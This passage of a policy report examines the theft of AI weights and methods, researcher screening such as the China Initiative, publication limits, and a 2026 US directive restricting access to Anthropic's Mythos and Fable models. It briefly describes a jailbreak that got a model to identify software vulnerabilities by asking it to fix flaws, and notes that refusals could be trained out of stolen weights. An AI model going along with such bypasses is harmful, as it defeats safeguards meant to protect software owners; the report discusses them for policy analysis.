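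Much of the complexity argument also doesn't apply to a weights file. The file is a finished product, so a thief with suitable chips gets the model's abilities without manufacturing anything. The developer's engineers needed tacit knowledge to choose the data and keep the training run stable, but the thief can benefit from their work without having that knowledge.

The thief will need that understanding to train the next model. Complexity also still matters for anything the thief builds around the stolen model. An air force that wants the model to fly a drone has to get the drone, its sensors and its radio links to work together.

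### What each AI asset is worth

Weights are the most useful asset on the first day, but they lose value as better models appear. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A thief who avoids a $200 million training bill by stealing a model's weights would still have to fund the training of a leading model a year later, which might cost $400 million to $700 million.

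The thief's supply of chips also affects how well the stolen model performs. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made large gains on hard problems by letting models use more computing power before they answer. A thief with few chips might have to run the model with less computing power, which would probably worsen its answers to the hardest questions.

Algorithmic secrets can make up for missing chips. A method that halves the computing power needed for training lets 50,000 chips do the work of 100,000. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A thief could therefore use some stolen methods without training a model from scratch.

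Methods usually require more skill to use than weights do. Settings that worked for one developer's model may fail on a model of a different size or on different chips. An experienced team can often work out what to change, while a weaker one may not know why the method failed. The East German results also suggest that stolen methods should help strong rivals most, though strong rivals are also the most likely to find the same methods without stealing them.

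**Documents on infrastructure** are the closest AI equivalent of a weapon blueprint. Linwei Ding would have needed a chip manufacturer and engineers in several specialities to build the whole system described in Google's files. Andrea Gilli told Gady that a country can't reproduce foreign technology by kidnapping one key engineer, as action films suggest, because the know-how is spread across many people. An engineer who brings both documents and experience is still more useful than the documents alone.

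### A worked example

A simple illustration, with invented figures, shows how these differences affect a lead. Suppose a rival is eight months behind, meaning that its best model is as good as the leader's best model was eight months ago. The rival progresses at 60% of the leader's speed. After a year:

Months behind = months behind at the start + 12 − (12 × rival's speed)

Without theft, a rival that starts 8 months behind and makes 7.2 months of progress while the leader makes 12 ends up 12.8 months behind (8 + 12 − 7.2). If it steals the leader's current model at the start and its speed does not change, it ends up 4.8 months behind (0 + 12 − 7.2). Stolen methods reduce the final gap by raising the rival's speed.

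| Rival's speed, as a share of the leader's | Months behind after a year, no weights stolen | Months behind after a year, weights stolen at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, no stolen methods | 12.8 | 4.8 |
| 80%, with useful stolen methods | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| 100%, with very useful stolen methods | 8.0 | 0 |

Stealing the weights gains the rival eight months at once. At 60% speed it then falls another 0.4 months behind every month, so after 20 months it is eight months behind again. Stealing methods that raise its speed to 80% gains it only 2.4 months in the first year, and would take 40 months to match the gain from the weights. Methods also go out of date, so the rival would probably have to keep stealing new ones to stay at 80%. An insider who stays for years could therefore be more useful to it than a single break-in.

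The figure of 4.8 months generously assumes that the rival can improve the stolen model as easily as if it had built it. Suppose instead that the rival can only run the model, while its own research continues from where it was. After a year, its own best model is still slightly worse than the stolen one. The rival is then 12 months behind, only 0.8 months less than without the theft, although it has been able to use a better model all year.

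The gain from theft is probably between 4.8 and 12 months. A competent rival could train the stolen model further or use it to train its own models, but it would lack some of the original team's know-how. The exception is a stolen model that can do AI research, the case Aschenbrenner fears most, because it would speed up the rival's later progress as well as improve its starting point.

### How far behind Chinese models are

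Published estimates do not use the same unit. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, which put the difference in performance between American and Chinese models at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure continues the trend Bloomberg Intelligence described.

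Other estimates measure the gap in months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its four-month figure from a Mozilla report. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

No fixed rule converts a percentage into months, and a small difference in average scores can hide a large one on difficult tasks. For example, when the British and American governments tested Kimi K3's ability to exploit 41 known weaknesses in browser software, it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference.

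The gap limits what one theft of weights can achieve. If Chinese developers are four months behind, stealing the best American model on sale would advance them by at most four months. Stealing a stronger, unreleased model could gain them more, and public comparisons provide little information about such models.

### Why theft's share is hard to isolate

According to Bloomberg Intelligence, American developers use plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as they can, while Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency. On that account, Chinese research deserves much of the credit for narrowing the gap between American and Chinese models. Ahmed links a possible widening of the gap to export controls, the state of Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. Because these pressures are arriving together, it will be hard to tell which one was responsible if Chinese models do fall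 back.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the sources of Chinese capability into homegrown ones (computing power, talent and data) and American-derived ones (smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff, and help from American models in doing the work). They think distillation deserves special attention because it may matter a great deal and developers could do something about it. They do not show that theft matters more than the other sources.

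Espionage and returning staff share one entry in that list, and they are hard to separate in practice because a returning engineer may bring both general skill and secrets. Published research also makes it harder to tell where a technique came from. Chinese developers who use the same technique as an American company may have read about it in a paper, found it themselves, learned it from a new colleague or stolen it.

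The causes also multiply one another's effects, so there may be no single correct way to say how much of a gain came from theft. Suppose a developer doubles its number of chips by smuggling and doubles what each chip can do with a stolen method. Its effective computing power rises from one unit to four, a gain of three. The method adds one of those three units if it comes before the extra chips and two if it comes after, so it accounts for either a third or two-thirds of the same gain.

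Even if a theft were confirmed, it would still be unclear how soon the developer that took the technology would have made the same progress alone. Glitz and Meyersson could estimate this for East Germany because they had the thieves' own records and twenty years of figures for the East and West German economies. There is no comparable public record of what Chinese AI developers have taken.

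## Do limits on who may do AI research work?

Governments have restricted people who might steal AI technology before learning how much stolen technology helps a rival. Britain and the United States both screen foreign researchers, and American rules also limit what some of them may see and require many to declare who pays them. Economists have measured part of the harm from these restrictions in lost grants, papers and researchers, but nobody has a good count of the thefts the restrictions have prevented.

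### The main controls

In late 2026 the two countries cover different people.

| Control | Who faces it in the United States | Who faces it in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Visa screening | Foreign applicants in sensitive fields. A 2020 ban covers Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's military | Most foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects, including AI. Citizens of the EU and allies such as the US and Japan are exempt |
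| Licences to see technology | Foreign staff who are not permanent residents or refugees, if the technology is controlled | No general equivalent inside the country |
| Security clearance | People who handle classified information, nearly all of them citizens | People who handle secret government material |
| Disclosure of foreign funding | Applicants for federal research grants, and universities that receive large foreign gifts or contracts | No general public register |
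| Criminal law | Anyone who steals a trade secret | Anyone who helps a foreign intelligence service, or takes a trade secret for a foreign power |

**Visa screening** happens before a researcher arrives. American officers can send an application in a sensitive field to Washington for further review. The 2020 ban applies to Chinese applicants depending on where they have studied or worked. In Britain, applicants to the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) tell the Foreign Office what they plan to research, what they have done before and who will pay. Officials judge whether the knowledge could help a foreign weapons programme, and applicants need a certificate from them to get a visa. ATAS covered only students until 2021, when the government added researchers.

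If the job and the employee's status require a **deemed-export licence**, the employer applies to the Commerce Department after hiring and keeps the technology away from the employee until the licence arrives. This affects chip engineers more than most people who train models, although officials can add a licence requirement quickly, as they did in the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models.

An employer's **background check** usually confirms a person's identity, qualifications and criminal record. For a **clearance**, officials also examine finances, travel and foreign relatives, interview people who know the applicant, and keep checking after they grant it. Most AI developers' staff never handle classified information, so they don't need a clearance. An American developer usually can't hire only citizens, because US law generally forbids employers from rejecting permanent residents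 or refugees over citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it.

**Disclosure rules** apply to researchers who want public money. Applicants for US federal grants must list their foreign jobs and funding, and the agency can check the list against their publications. Someone who hides a Chinese salary may lose the grant or face a fraud charge. Since 2022 federal law has also barred grants to members of certain talent programmes run by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

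American **limits on joint projects** usually work through funding too. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China without special approval. Britain has relied more on advice, including the official Trusted Research guidance from 2019. Officials used to handle worrying partnerships through what Wonkhe calls "a quiet word with senior leaders", which is why MI5's public alert in September was so unusual. A 2023 law would let England's university regulator monitor overseas funding, but that provision is meant to protect free speech and was not in force when MI5 issued the alert.

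### The China Initiative

The best-documented attempt to police researchers began in November 2018, when the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop Chinese economic espionage. Only a small share of its cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, according to *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025). Many were about "research integrity", which mostly meant that a scientist with US federal funding had not disclosed a Chinese post or income.

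*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academic scientists were openly investigated and that prosecutors charged about two dozen of them. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases by December 2021 across all types of defendant, including hackers and companies. Courts had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants by then, though many cases were still open.

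Several of the academic cases collapsed. Police arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later a judge dismissed all the charges because prosecutors had concluded they could not sustain them (Thomas, 2022). Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, had not disclosed a part-time job at a Chinese university. A jury convicted him, but the judge threw out the fraud counts (Thomas, 2022, *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*). An appeals court overturned the one remaining conviction in 2024.

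Some prosecutions succeeded. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese origin, of lying about his ties to a university in Wuhan. He later took a post in Shenzhen. The department also counted the prosecution of the MSS officer Xu Yanjun, which was plainly about espionage, among the Initiative's cases.

Matthew Olsen, who headed the department's national security division, ended the Initiative in a February 2022 speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*. He said that grouping the cases under one name had fed a "harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China. He also promised to be "relentless in defending our country from China", according to WorldECR (2022).

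The Initiative is weak evidence about whether clearances or limits on access work, because prosecutors in the academic cases mostly punished incomplete paperwork after the fact and did not control who could open which files. It is much better evidence of what happens to a research community that thinks the government suspects it.

### What happened to the scientists

The most direct study, *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), compared two groups of scientists in the United States. The first group was 6,926 scientists who had each written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. The second was 13,685 scientists with similar careers whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. After 2018 the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than it would have if it had kept pace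 with the second. By the end of 2021, about 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the second.

Many of the scientists with Chinese co-authors changed topics, and those who did lost less funding on average than those who did not. In the most sensitive fields, such as electronics and nanotechnology, those who changed topics lost more. Changing topics also did not clearly protect scientists of Asian descent, whom the researchers identified by running names through software.

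The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began its own investigations in 2018, and by July 2021 these had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that life scientists with past Chinese co-authors then published about 2% fewer papers than comparable colleagues, and that citations to their work fell by about 10%. The pandemic also disrupted work with China, but the decline had begun in 2019.

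Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, most often because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Xie and colleagues warn that the results probably exaggerate the harm because the respondents were volunteers. Many who think about leaving may also never do so. Returns to China sped up after 2018, but they had been rising for years, and the people who left were a very small share of all Chinese-origin scientists in the United States.

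In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found that US–China tensions also made ethnically Chinese students 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Formal policy changes alone could not explain this, so the researchers point to perceived hostility. If they are right, a government could repeal a rule and still lose students, and how officials talk about a rule may matter as much as its text.

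Chinese science suffered too, which makes the Initiative's overall effect harder to judge. Aghion and colleagues estimate that Chinese researchers with American co-authors lost 6% of their yearly citations. Their rougher calculation suggests that without the Initiative, researchers in China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. Flynn and colleagues found no such decline in productivity in China, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

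A government that mainly wants to slow China down might count those losses as a success. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute notes in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* that joint technical research peaked in 2019, and infers that policies to protect research are having an effect. The effect is on collaboration, though. Losing an American co-author may weaken a Chinese physicist's next paper, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying files. The two countries also remain closely tied in AI research. A study by the research-tracking company alphaXiv, cited in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), found that no other pair of countries has collaborated as often on AI since 2018.

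None of these studies separates AI from other fields. Li and colleagues found that unusually many scientists in some fields, including engineering and computing, stopped publishing. But AI researchers can move to well-paid company jobs where they publish little, and a publication database would count some of them as lost.

### Who the limits would keep out

A broad nationality rule would remove a large part of the American AI workforce. The usual evidence is data on authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with the country of their first degree used as a proxy for country of birth. The Economist found that about 35% of authors at American institutions at the 2025 conference had a first degree from China, up from 27% in 2019. About as many had one from the United States, so roughly two-thirds had earned theirs abroad.

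Conference authors are an imperfect sample because American companies now publish less. The Economist also looked at 483 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is much lower than 35%, but losing 15% of its staff would still hurt a frontier developer.

Top Chinese AI researchers already in the United States mostly stay. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The ten included Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI. One such founder may matter more to China's AI industry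 than dozens of ordinary returnees, so the concern about training a rival's engineers is reasonable.

According to the *research and development* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. These figures imply that the flow was still about 55% of its 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the total decline came in a single year. That was long after the China Initiative had ended, so the Initiative can't be the whole explanation. The Economist mentions funding cuts, visa uncertainty and suspicion of Chinese researchers' loyalties, as well as better universities and jobs in China. The share of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees who had stayed in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025.

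DeepSeek shows how far a Chinese developer can get with people whom American visa rules could not affect. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), by Johnston and Zegart of the Hoover Institution, examines the people who wrote the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 with traceable affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree.

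Johnston and Zegart also found that 80 of the authors had worked or studied in the United States, that these were the most cited group, and that most were now in China. They see this as a failure to keep people, but a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers will mostly contain people who ended up in China. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States, which is the better way to measure how many leave, and found the opposite.

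### China's own limits

China limits which of its own AI staff can go abroad. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that since early 2026 the government has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By late September it had begun telling some AI and chipmaking executives that their spouses and children also needed permission to leave the country, even for short trips. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that on 15 September China introduced exit bans for citizens it considers a danger to the country's industrial or technological security.

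According to Bloomberg, officials grew more worried about losing technology and talent after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion. Beijing later made Meta undo the deal.

These limits are good evidence that Chinese officials, like supporters of American restrictions, think people take valuable knowledge with them when they leave. The limits may also backfire. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. Some who choose to leave would want to work in the United States, so an American ban on Chinese researchers would help Beijing keep them.

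### A hundred false alarms

Spies are hard to screen for because they are rare. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 researchers, two of whom are foreign agents, and uses a check that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and real checks are probably less accurate.

Agents flagged = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

Innocent people flagged = 1,998 × 0.05 = about 100

The check has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of flagging both agents, but it will also flag about 100 innocent people. A manager who treated a flag as proof would then be wrong about 98% of the time.

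A second check on the flagged group helps a lot if it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes. It would leave about five innocent people and, on average, 1.6 agents, so a person flagged by both checks would have about a one in four chance of being an agent. The chance of catching both agents would drop to 66%. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a researcher whom the first check flagged for having family in China is likely to be flagged again for the same reason.

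A nationality rule does worse with the same numbers. If 700 of the 2,000 are citizens of the country running the agents, excluding them removes 698 innocent people and both agents, but if the agents are among the other 1,300, the rule stops neither. An intelligence service that knows about the rule has good reason to recruit people it doesn't cover.

The timing of a check matters too. Linwei Ding had been at Google for more than two years before he began copying files, so even a perfect check when he was hired would probably have found nothing.

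### The defenders' reply

Supporters of screening can accept this arithmetic and still want the check, because one insider can do enormous harm. The example has about 55 false alarms for each agent caught, so the check is worthwhile if an agent would do at least 55 times as much damage as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $50,000 in interviews and delay, catching an agent has to prevent about $2.8 million in damage, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If a false alarm drives away a researcher worth $2 million to the laboratory, the figure rises to about $111 million. The case for screening therefore depends heavily on what happens to people after they are flagged, which can go very badly, as it did in the Gang Chen case.

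Supporters also argue that deterrence leaves no record. A foreign intelligence service that expects careful vetting may never send anyone, and the laboratory's files would then contain only false alarms. This argument is reasonable, but the files would look the same if no spy had ever wanted to enter the laboratory. The service might also break into the network instead, in which case vetting would have changed the method of theft without preventing it.

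Their best argument is that checks need not use nationality. A developer can vet everyone who is able to copy model weights, regardless of nationality, and no one else. If 100 people have that access, the same check produces about five false alarms. The background checks that Gekker and colleagues propose come close to this. Checks on conduct are fairer still, because they are based on things like unexplained downloads or an undeclared second company, both of which Ding had.

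Such checks can be biased. An investigator choosing among a hundred alerts may start with the Chinese names. The NIH inquiries looked for undisclosed money from any foreign country, yet 90% of the publicly disclosed cases involved China. *Pandora's Box* reports that the agency's director later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers. A laboratory can limit this bias by setting the threshold for an investigation in advance and hiding each person's name until they cross it.

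### The missing data

Governments and companies already hold much of the data in dispute. The British government knows how many people it refuses under ATAS, and American officials know how many visas and export licences they deny. It would be useful to follow a sample of the people they refused. If many went to work for Chinese military laboratories, screening looks like it targeted the right people. If most joined ordinary universities in Canada or Germany, it mainly moved talent to other countries.

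Companies could measure how often their checks fail without publishing anyone's name. To measure false alarms, they could record how many people each check flagged, how many of those an investigation cleared, and how many of the cleared people then resigned. To estimate how many agents they miss, they could hire testers to pose as insiders and count how many get through.

Deterrence is harder but not impossible to test. If a government introduced vetting at some laboratories a year before others, researchers could compare attempted thefts at both, including network intrusions, to see whether vetting prevented theft or only led thieves to use other methods. Much of that evidence would be secret, but a panel with access to it could report a conclusion without revealing the details, as the Corson panel did in 1982.

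## Limits on publishing and on access to models

Besides vetting who enters a laboratory, developers and governments can limit what leaves it by delaying papers, leaving out methods or restricting who may use a finished model. Frontier developers have held back papers and methods for years without being ordered to. In June 2026 the US government required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models, but it withdrew the requirement after 18 days.

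### How developers stopped publishing

Directive 189's promise of open research never covered work that companies pay for themselves, so each frontier developer could set its own policy.

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code. But in a January 2016 email that OpenAI released eight years later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said publicly that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

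In February 2019 OpenAI described a language model called GPT-2 in a paper but withheld the weights of the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. Because the paper explained how to build the model, two computer scientists from Brown University had built their own version by August with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

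When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. The same month, in *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress.

Google restricted publication later, and more for commercial reasons. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had also blocked publication of research showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals,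 which would mean the restrictions hid the model's weaknesses as well as the company's methods.

Nobody has measured how much this secrecy slows rivals, but some cases are informative. OpenAI released a preview of its o1 reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, and published its own method. OpenAI's secrecy therefore delayed DeepSeek by four months at most, and by less if DeepSeek would have needed some of that time anyway. But cases like this are easy to find because the rival succeeded, and they leave out any method that no rival has rediscovered.

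The effect on science is clearer in biology. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to, but the company didn't release the code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, partly because they couldn't check the results. DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use in November, after a delay that held up university biologists. By then, *Nature* reported, the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance had produced their own versions of the model.

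### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. From April 2026 the company let only selected organisations use Mythos, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their systems. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

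American officials were already uneasy about some of the partners. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the government had approved 111 organisations. Anthropic then disclosed that it had admitted about 50 more, and took several days to name them. One of these was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, which officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access as soon as the White House asked.

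There is little public evidence against SK Telecom. It had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The company denies any ties. The concern was about its parent, SK Group, which has large interests in China. Yet SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, had gained access to Mythos at the same time.

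The directive followed a separate dispute. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, found a jailbreak, a way round one of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify vulnerabilities in some software by asking it to read the software and fix its flaws. Amazon told the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

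The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it (Albergotti, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

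Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon's researchers had obtained code for exploiting a flaw in one case, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already signed a letter supporting its position. If a Chinese model could do the same, denying Fable to foreigners protected very little in this instance. The government had a stronger reason to worry about Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at such work than any other model.

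### An untested legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

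Officials often send chip companies private letters of this kind, usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out several objections to the controls. A customer who uses Fable over the internet receives its answers but not the model, and the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. Nor did the department say what controlled product the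 models were needed to develop, produce or use. The law firm does accept that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence.

Legion, a legal software start-up with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. The government withdrew the controls a week later, before a court had decided whether they were lawful.

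The government did not publish the letter, so its treatment of foreign staff was unclear. Some reports said only US citizens could use the models, while Mayer Brown described a restriction on any "foreign person". If that term had its usual meaning in export law, Anthropic's staff with green cards could have kept working on Mythos.

### Access returns in stages

On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. He allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American institutions and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He did not mention Fable. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June.

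| Period in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Selected partners | The public, where Anthropic offers its models |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 to 30 June | Approved American institutions, including their foreign staff | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| From 1 July | Approved American institutions, with wider access under discussion | The public again |

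As concessions, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to powerful models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

By December 2026 there was no public sign that the government had reimposed the controls, and neither model needed a licence under them. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of its November rule on remote use of advanced chips, does not mention models.

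The government still influences access to models without a formal control. After 30 June, Anthropic continued to consult officials before giving more partners access to Mythos. At the government's request, OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it shared with the government. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the executive order Trump signed on 2 June expressly creates no mandatory licensing for AI models. But after what happened to Anthropic, a developer might reasonably wonder how voluntary the process is.

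Allies had less chance to negotiate. Woodward and Rogoyski note that foreign users had no contractual remedy and suggest that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatile policy weakens global AI safety and governance.

### Hacking, theft and everything else

The directive is a poor precedent for controls against theft. Fable's customers never had its weights, so cutting them off did not make the weights harder to steal. The cutoff could have hindered distillation, but the distillers Anthropic has accused had already got round the company's refusal to serve China. The ban on foreign staff was the part most relevant to insider theft, and Lutnick dropped it after two weeks.

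Albergotti reports, citing one unnamed source, that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this in talks about the directive. Even if the suspicion was correct, using a model without permission is different from taking its weights.

The main public reason for the directive was hacking, but the directive cut off every other use too. Legion, for example, was making legal software. Lutnick's fear of foreign military intelligence could cover translating intercepted messages or planning operations, but officials gave no public evidence about those uses. The classifier that settled the dispute was much better targeted, because it blocks a type of request, whoever makes it, and allows most of Fable's other uses.

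### Would more secrecy make AI safer?

Fable and Mythos also illustrate the safety argument for guarding weights. Because they share an underlying model, someone who stole Fable's weights could run it without the classifiers and get much of what makes Mythos dangerous. Some refusals that Anthropic trained into the model might remain, but the thief could try to remove them with further training.

Supporters of secrecy add that after a theft, the leading developer would lose time it could have spent on safety, which was Aschenbrenner's main worry. Protecting the lead helps only if the developer uses that time for safety work. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before Fable's launch by moving staff from other teams. That was a serious effort, but it also suggests that a developer may leave a lot of safety work until shortly before a release.

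The opposing worry is that secrecy stops outsiders from finding dangerous flaws. Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private organisations had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, but researchers at Amazon found a way round one of them within days of the model's release. They needed access to the model, but not to its weights or training methods. A developer can therefore guard its weights and still let many outsiders look for flaws. Whether to keep methods and internal results secret is a harder choice, because outsiders may need them to judge how fast the technology is advancing.

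#### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in November 2026. Anthropic had given it access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

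Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. This is plausible, because a rival could use data on which kinds of research AI can accelerate to decide where to use its own models. But Anthropic also benefits from keeping that knowledge to itself, and without the evidence, readers can't judge how much of the redaction was necessary for safety.

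Faster AI research strengthens the case for both secrecy and openness. A rival would gain more from Anthropic's methods, but the public also has less time to react to a problem that the company has missed or played down. METR said separately that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Outside review was therefore useful despite the redactions, because readers learned the estimate and the correction to the company's earlier account. However, they could not check how METR had weighed the best evidence.

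#### The cryptographic findings

The case for temporary secrecy is stronger when publication would expose other people's systems to attack. On 5 December 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

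The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both now plan to adopt those standards by mid-2027. Security researchers have long kept flaws private while the people responsible fix them, and replacing cryptography across the internet takes much longer than updating one program.

The method is now worth stealing too, because a state that obtained it might be able to read other countries' protected messages without the AI model that discovered it. Guarding a few documents and briefing only the people who need to know is a proportionate response.

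It is unclear how long this secrecy can help, because two companies made discoveries of this kind independently and a third developer, perhaps in China, may do so as well. Meanwhile, a bank's security team knows that some algorithms are weak but not which to replace first. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. This confirmation gives outsiders more reason to believe the claim than the companies' word alone, without revealing the method to attackers.

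### Rivals that watch each other

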